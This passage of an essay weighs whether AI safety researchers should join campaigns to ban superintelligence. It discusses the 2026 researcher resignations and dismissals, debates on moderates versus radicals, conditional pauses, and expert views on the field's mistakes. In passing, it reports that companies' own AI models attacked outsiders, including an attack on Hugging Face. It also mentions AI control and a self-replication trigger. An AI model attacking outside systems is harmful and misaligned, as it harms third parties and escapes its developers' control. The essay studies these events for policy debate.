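Sobel introduced his bill in the House of Commons on the day Coxon resigned. ControlAI had prepared it long before, and no published account suggests that Coxon knew about it. Sanders filed his bill two weeks after the resignation, and had already cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing on the dangers of AI. It is therefore easier to document how researchers' candour influenced the ban campaign than the reverse.

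Most of the researchers also differed from the campaign in what they wanted. Steele asked companies to slow down. Coxon told the BBC that a slowdown would have to include China. He came closest to the campaigners when he suggested "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which in this report's terms is a pause. He has also said that current models pose no risk of extinction, and that the danger comes from systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

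A campaigner could reply that moderate demands are what a radical flank should produce. After MIRI and ControlAI had spent two years asking for prohibition, a request to slow down may have sounded mild enough for an engineer to make. But Simpson and colleagues' experiments suggest that radical demands, unlike radical tactics, do little to help moderates. The people who spoke in September had a simpler reason to expect a hearing, since the companies themselves had just admitted that their models had attacked outsiders.

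If the calls did let researchers speak, it is also hard to explain why they took so long to work. The pause letter appeared three and a half years before the "dam break", and the statement on superintelligence nearly a year before it. Between them came a few resignations and the partly anonymous letter of 2024. A slow build-up fits the threshold model, in which nothing visible happens until the chain starts. But if the attack on Hugging Face had come in 2024, when fewer people had signed anything, it might have started the chain just as well. There is no way to test what would have happened that summer without the campaign, and the employees who could say what they had read and whom they had trusted have mostly talked about the hacks.

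Another explanation is the bargaining power that Curi describes, together with the companies' loose rules about posting on X. In his post criticising OpenAI, Korbak added that he was "very happy" to be allowed to write it. The employees who hid their names in 2024 were not confident that they could speak openly.

### What happened to those who spoke

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which he had not held long enough to keep, but still owned shares in OpenAI. Within a week he went from having almost no public profile to being one of the best-known people in AI safety. In October he proposed AI rules for New York City, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026). Politicians and journalists now consult him more than they would have in August, but his fame doesn't show whether a laboratory would hire him again.

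Christiano seems to have kept his standing with at least one developer despite his warning. OpenAI announced in the same period that he was joining the board of its non-profit foundation. He is unusually eminent, though, and his views were already known when OpenAI chose him.

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three of the employees who had posted warnings in September, Balesni, Korbak and Wang. The BBC understood that the company dismissed them for allegedly mishandling sensitive information and not for raising safety concerns, according to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling 'sensitive information'*. The BBC didn't identify its source, and the three dispute the company's account, so the report adds little to what OpenAI had already said. David Robinson, a leading member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, had resigned the week before. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded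 optimism" had made things dangerous, Geo News reported.

The dismissals didn't end the public warnings, at least at Anthropic. In November, ten weeks after Hubinger and Marks had spoken, Tao Lin, who works on safeguards there, predicted that broadly superhuman AI could arrive in about 15 months and leave people permanently unemployable. *'All humans will become unemployable'* (Gupta, 2026) reports the forecast and describes Lin as a current employee. However, his forecast was about work and government welfare, which may have been easier to discuss publicly than whether his employer should stop.

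Some employees organised to get protection. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's thread. The group wants stronger safeguards and intends to help workers hold companies to their safety promises. Mishkin asked people who were thinking of leaving to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". Such a group directly addresses the fear of retaliation, which none of the open letters calling for a halt tried to do.

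Opinion in Washington about outspoken researchers was split. Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley both called for investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna described the warnings as a wake-up call for Congress. But a source close to the Trump administration told Curi that OpenAI's researchers had "neutered" the company and that it no longer led on policy. Policymakers complained that AI companies opposed regulation at some points and supported it at others. A White House official, however, called OpenAI an incredible partner. If the source's view is common in the administration, then when employees change their company's position, the new position may carry less weight with the government they hoped to persuade.

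## Should safety researchers keep out of ban campaigns?

Most of the researchers who spoke out in September 2026 asked for something milder than a ban, so they still have to decide whether to join campaigns for one. The field has argued about this since at least September 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate on pausing AI. Much of the argument is about how the choice would affect researchers' standing. Some people expect technical colleagues to stop trusting researchers who campaign, while others expect politicians and the public to stop trusting researchers who soften their message.

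### Driving away the people who understand the models

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, described two ways the field might develop. In the first, AI safety becomes the community that knows most about the newest models. Promising machine learning researchers come because they enjoy talking about how the models work, and they pick up the main ideas of alignment there. When the public demands regulation, plenty of competent people are ready to make the new institutions work. In the second, AI safety comes to resemble the environmental movement, reaching more people but alienating many of the most competent ones. Its members exaggerate the dangers of existing models to win support, and they obstruct useful alignment research because it might also make AI more capable, much as some environmentalists block nuclear power.

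Ngo thought that campaigning for a pause risked pushing the field towards the protest movement. He said his descriptions of the better and worse futures were caricatures, but he knew of cases that pointed to the worse one. Someone had told a friend of his that machine learning researchers were "worse than Hitler", and some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem.

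One reader suggested that the opposite might happen. The technical community could make slow progress, fail to solve the problem in time and draw more talent into building powerful models, while the protest movement won legislation and large sums for safety. Ngo accepted that his stories appealed mainly to intuition. He added that he too wanted AI development to go more slowly, and that people disagreed more about culture than about policy. Another reader thought Ngo had misunderstood why people were turning to a pause. This reader said they were doing so because they believed less time was left to solve alignment, not because they had decided it was hopeless. The same reader guessed that environmentalism had taken at least five years to go wrong, which might be more time than AI safety had left.

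The loss of talent that Ngo feared hasn't happened so far. Students and computer science departments have become more interested in safety since the pause letter. But the campaign groups also stayed small, so the field's culture may never have shifted enough to test his prediction. Some campaigners do talk the way he described. Holly Elmore, for example, has called work at an AI laboratory "evil", which is close to what his friend heard.

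Since April 2023, people had been telling Elmore that campaigners would taint everyone, that companies would stop cooperating with safety researchers, and that uncouth newcomers would upset relationships in Washington. She replied with an example from animal welfare, where she used to work. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, was pleased when the meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a start-up working on them, while the Humane League ran social media campaigns against Tyson. In her experience, radical vegans made it easier for the "reasonable ones" to get into institutions.

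The comparison is weakest on access, because the Good Food Institute can work without Tyson's permission, but METR can't test an unreleased model unless its owner agrees. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave METR more access in the same year that a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house and legislators introduced two bills to ban superintelligence. The companies evidently could tell evaluators from campaigners. Elmore's further claim that radicals make moderates more welcome has less support, since most of the experiments on radical flanks found no such benefit and the rest found a small one.

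### Who corrects a campaigner

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gives a different argument for keeping some distance from ban campaigns. He calls people radicals if they advocate costly restrictions on AI, as PauseAI and MIRI do, and moderates if they look for cheap safeguards that companies might adopt. He argues that moderates' work keeps their thinking more accurate. He spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff, who know a great deal about AI, judge him harshly when he bluffs, and often teach him something. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they have to win. Shlegeris thinks radicals' daily work therefore gives them little reason to be careful, and he finds many of them sloppy and too attached to slogans.

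He didn't claim that this makes moderates right about strategy, and he thinks working inside an AI company also carries substantial risks for a person's judgement. But if campaigning does make researchers less accurate, their colleagues would have good reason to trust them less.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates are people selected "to believe nice-sounding moderate things". He cited two reports associated with Open Philanthropy. He said the first gave a median date of about 2050 for human-level AI, which he thought absurd in retrospect. He said the second estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe, partly by assuming only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI that acts on its own. Other readers pointed out that the first report dated from 2020, not 2021 as he had said, and gave a wide range of dates. They also noted that the 80% was the chance of strong incentives to build a much more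 specific kind of system. Yudkowsky accepted the factual corrections.

The exchange fits Shlegeris's theory fairly well, because a leading radical got some facts wrong and informed readers corrected him. It also shows that a campaigner can get this kind of correction by arguing where informed people will read it. But Yudkowsky's main charge remains unanswered, since a group of experts can agree on a comfortable view and correct one another only on the details.

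Other readers worried that as researchers befriend company staff and spend more time with them, they may find it harder to conclude that the staff are doing harm, and may come to share their assumptions about what is practical. Shlegeris also agreed that moderates are less free to criticise companies in public, though he said he could be blunt in private, including in fairly large groups.

One reader accepted what Shlegeris said about campaigning, but thought the case for worrying about AI was strong enough for campaigners to win without misleading anyone. A PauseAI volunteer with a background in machine learning objected to the stereotype. One of the group's campaigns was about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and the organisers considered how DeepMind's staff would feel. But the volunteer admitted having trouble holding real two-way conversations with people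 at frontier developers, and Shlegeris claims that being able to hold them is the advantage moderates have.

Some of Field's respondents scorned dramatic passages, which suggests that careless argument does damage credibility. Yet they found Russell the most convincing, and he had signed the pause letter. Academics can judge how carefully a colleague argues by reading her papers, and her signature on a letter adds little to that.

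What moderates gain from their access is harder to judge. Asked for results, Shlegeris said companies were now researching AI control (safeguards meant to work even against an uncooperative model) and that Google DeepMind had put it in its safety plan. A sceptic thought the idea was so obvious that companies would probably have taken it up anyway, but Shlegeris thought he and his colleagues had made a big difference by working out the details.

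### What public pressure does to companies

During the 2023 debate week, *Aim for Conditional AI Pauses* argued that a popular campaign would damage safety research. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* credits the piece to the pseudonymous AnonResearcherAtMajorAILab. It estimated that a campaign can get about five words across to the public, so its demand would be crude. Companies would then put their effort into safety work that looks good to the public, and in the extreme case would replace their safety teams with compliance and publicity departments. Alignment would suffer more than most fields because its best work is technical, hard to explain and, in the author's view, mostly done inside the companies.

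Governments could make the same mistake. If the public turned against the common method of training models on human ratings of their answers, legislators might burden it with rules. Companies might then switch to letting AI improve itself, which the author considered much more dangerous.

The author preferred to lobby companies, AI researchers and policymakers for a conditional pause. Development would stop once a model passed tests for dangerous abilities, and resume when its developer could show that the danger would not arise. One possible trigger was a model completing 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and keep running without human help, with 80% reliability. More people would support this than an immediate halt, because nobody would have to give up what they were already doing. Researchers would also have stronger models to study during the pause.

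The author tentatively ranked a worldwide permanent halt as the best option on the list, if governments could achieve it, but set it aside as unrealistic. This opponent of public campaigning therefore disagreed with ban advocates mostly about what was feasible and how to achieve it. The author, a company researcher, may have used a pseudonym because she did not want to say all this under her own name, though people use pseudonyms for many reasons.

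Elmore expected pressure to have the opposite effect. In 2023 she predicted that enough of it might lead companies to beg the evaluation group that later became METR to test their models. She pointed to polls from that August in which 82% of American adults wanted to go slowly with AI and 58% supported a six-month pause. However, support in a poll does not by itself put pressure on companies. Rethink Priorities, a research group where Elmore had worked, repeated an earlier pause poll and found 51% in favour, compared with 58% to 61% in the original.

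Something close to her prediction came true in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic let METR's staff in. But intrusions by the companies' own models and protests by company employees had come first, so it is hard to say how much the campaigners contributed. The pseudonymous author was right that companies care about appearances, but the campaigns did not create that problem, since OpenAI's communications staff were already searching papers for unflattering implications before anyone had called for a pause. The evaluator agreements suggest that outside pressure can sometimes achieve more than publicity.

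The belief that public messages can't include conditions also looks weaker than it did in 2023. The 2025 statement on superintelligence attracted many signatures despite containing two conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of pause protests, proposing a conditional pause agreed first by company leaders, then by the United States and China, and then internationally. The protesters had thus adopted part of their critic's proposal.

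### Whether moderates make the race respectable

Simon Lermen's essay *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* tells a story about explorers in a collapsing cave. His argument implies that a researcher can hurt the case for stopping just by offering something milder. In the story, a big rock falls from the ceiling. This would be a good moment to turn back, but the moderates use it to persuade the reckless explorers to put on helmets. Lermen also describes a deliberate version of this, in which someone invents a compromise to make a position they want to discredit look extreme.

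The attack on Hugging Face resembles the rock in this analogy, and Amodei's embedded evaluators are somewhat like the helmets. The aftermath partly supports Lermen. The British government declined to back the bill to ban superintelligence and proposed four guardrails instead, much as he would predict. But the attack also helped ban advocates, whose bills in London and Washington got far more attention than they could have expected a few months earlier. The helmets may also be worth having, because the moderates saved some lives if the explorers were never going to turn back. Evidence about anyone's reputation can't show whether turning back was possible.

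In a 2023 essay, the ban advocates Leahy and Gabe argued that moderates were already doing this kind of damage. Companies had begun to publish responsible scaling policies, in which they promised stronger safeguards as their models grew more dangerous. Leahy and Gabe complained that Amodei had used these policies to present a moratorium as the extreme end of an extreme position, and that safety researchers were louder in praising the policies than in admitting they wanted a halt. When the two asked politicians to stop AI development, people told them that most of the field disagreed.

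In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark asks researchers to choose between two groups: people who want to race to superintelligence safely, because they think someone will build it anyway, and people who don't want to race at all. Both groups signed the 2023 extinction statement. He regards the October 2025 statement as a convenient way to separate them, and says he personally invited the heads of all the American frontier developers to sign it, without success. In his view, the first group tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

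Readers pointed to several people who fit neither camp. One had signed the 2023 statement and would have signed the 2025 one if it had required only scientific consensus and not public support as well. Others were unsure whether a halt was possible and wanted to fund both alignment research and efforts to stop the race. A critic answered that hardly anyone who claimed this middle position really held it. Another reader feared that naming two camps would deepen the division between them.

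Tegmark's division has since become less accurate. By November 2026 Amodei was asking for legislation that included limits on how fast AI can improve itself, so he wants both superintelligence and binding rules. A researcher who declines to sign may agree with him, distrust the wording, or fear for her job, and colleagues who take her silence as support for racing will often be wrong.

### The cost of hiding a view

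Leahy and Gabe also argued on moral grounds that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive, and that each person who does it makes it harder for the next one to speak. Much of this fits how preference falsification works. A reader objected that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance. By the same logic, a researcher who wants a ban can honestly support better testing. But the reader added that the campaigner would be dishonest if he misrepresented his preference for $20 elsewhere.

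Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks a softened message also fails to persuade. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) discusses SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares says the bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports, and he had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI could cause extinction. He pointed to politicians who saw AI regulation in general as protection for big companies or a gift to China. He thinks people sense something "fishy" when a person who fears extinction asks only for annual reports. A friend who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits the episode fits both theories.

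His other evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before publication, he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Famous strangers mostly didn't reply, and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised it privately. Most people who worked in AI also declined, and their opinions matter most to a safety researcher's career. The endorsements suggest that blunt talk can work on outsiders, especially those with a personal connection to the authors or their friends, but they don't show how colleagues react to it.

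Some indirect evidence supports the claim that a hidden view does more damage when it comes out. In Zhang's experiment, the Trump supporters who were most surprised by Nature's endorsement also lost the most trust in the journal. Jacob Coxon's case is more directly relevant. His critics probably attacked him more for denying that anyone had helped him than they could have for the help itself. Both cases suggest that a researcher who favours a ban would do better to say so early than to have someone else reveal it.

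But being honest requires much less than joining a campaign. One reader who disagreed with Soares about many things, and who held only that the threat was real and deserved more attention, still accepted that people should state their concerns without embarrassment. Soares distinguishes saying something bold from being rude, and thinks a researcher can politely tell a senator what she believes and then work with him on something smaller. His argument gives researchers no reason to ask for a ban they don't want.

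Speaking openly can be risky for company employees. Tegmark wrote that someone at a leading company would have signed the 2025 statement but feared the professional consequences. He invited such people to email him a pledge to sign if five or ten colleagues also did, so that a group could sign together without anyone going first. A commenter who appears to have worked at OpenAI replied that signers there would not suffer, because colleagues had supported SB 1047 without any trouble the commenter knew of. Another reader thought people also worried about how the company might change. A year later OpenAI dismissed three employees who had publicly criticised the industry, though, as far as anyone knows, not for signing anything.

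### What seventeen experts called mistakes

Safety researchers have also assessed their own field. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024 and published in 2024. One question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. The answers pointed in several directions:

| Mistake | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
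| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6, of whom 4 thought some people pushed extreme or strange views |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 5 |
| Following a few leading thinkers too readily | 4 |
| Being too close to the companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 3, while 1 expert favoured a pause |
| Neglecting public opinion and policy | 3 |

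Some of the experts were complaining about each other. Evan Hubinger thought that Conjecture, Leahy's company, had done outreach badly by attacking sensible proposals such as responsible scaling policies for not going far enough. Krueger thought the field was too afraid of sensational phrases such as "AI might take over". Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Despite their differences, Ngo and Elmore agreed in their interviews that the field focused too much on what individuals could achieve and too little on helping the rest of society solve the problem.

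Most of the experts didn't name pause campaigns as a mistake. Their most common complaints were about theory and insularity, and sceptical academics make the same complaints. This fits the view that alignment's poor reputation in universities had causes older than the calls to stop. But the figures count only the people who brought a subject up, and one expert could raise several. The interviewer chose the 17 experts partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several of the others criticised it. The earliest interviews also took place in the month of the pause letter, when campaigning had barely begun.

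### Dividing the work

People on both sides suggest that some should campaign while others do research. Shlegeris says he differs from the radicals partly because of specialisation. He is enthusiastic about many of their projects, has close friends working on them, and can imagine joining in one day. Elmore thinks the field has relied too heavily on persuading companies and officials from inside, and needs outside pressure too. She adds that campaigning needn't take anyone away from research, because it uses different skills and attracts new people, including herself. *Aim for Conditional AI Pauses* calls the arrangement "good cop / bad cop" and doubts it would work for AI, where the best policy is complicated and hard to identify.

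This would meet some of the objections. Ngo's technical community could keep its character if the protesters belonged to other organisations, evaluators could keep the access they depend on, and Shlegeris would still have informed people to argue with. But the campaigners would have even fewer such people, because the researchers most able to correct their mistakes would be keeping away. Somebody would have to check the campaign's factual claims, which a researcher can do without endorsing its demands.

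Keeping research and campaign organisations separate helps only if outsiders notice the separation. Even readers of the Effective Altruism Forum have confused PauseAI with Stop AI, and Leicht warns that shared donors make it easy to connect a research group with a protest. Separation therefore helps less than either side might hope, though it probably helps more with companies, which know the field well, than with politicians who don't.

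The division does little to answer Lermen's objection, because the moderates would still be offering the compromise that makes a ban look extreme. It answers Leahy's and Gabe's only if researchers who favour a ban say so when asked. A few people do something like this. Hubinger publishes his estimate of the risk while working at Anthropic, although he hasn't asked for a ban. Bengio has signed every major call to stop while leading an official scientific report that doesn't endorse them.

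A campaign needs some researchers, because much of its authority comes from names like Bengio and Hinton, but it doesn't need all of them. An eminent scientist's signature helps the campaign a great deal and carries little risk for her, while a doctoral student's adds almost nothing and may matter to the next hiring committee. Senior people therefore have a reason to sign first, and campaigners have a reason not to treat a junior researcher's silence as betrayal. If only famous people sign, however, outsiders can't tell how many others agree, and worried juniors get no sign that their colleagues share their view. Tegmark's conditional pledge would help with that, at least inside a single company.

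Researchers can also change roles. Krueger was a professor of AI before he spoke at pause protests, and Coxon trained models before he advised New York City on regulating them. Moving from campaigning into research may be harder, because a former campaigner would need the trust of the people whose work she had tried to stop. How they received her would be better evidence of the lasting harm campaigning does to a career than anything that happens to Hinton or Bengio.
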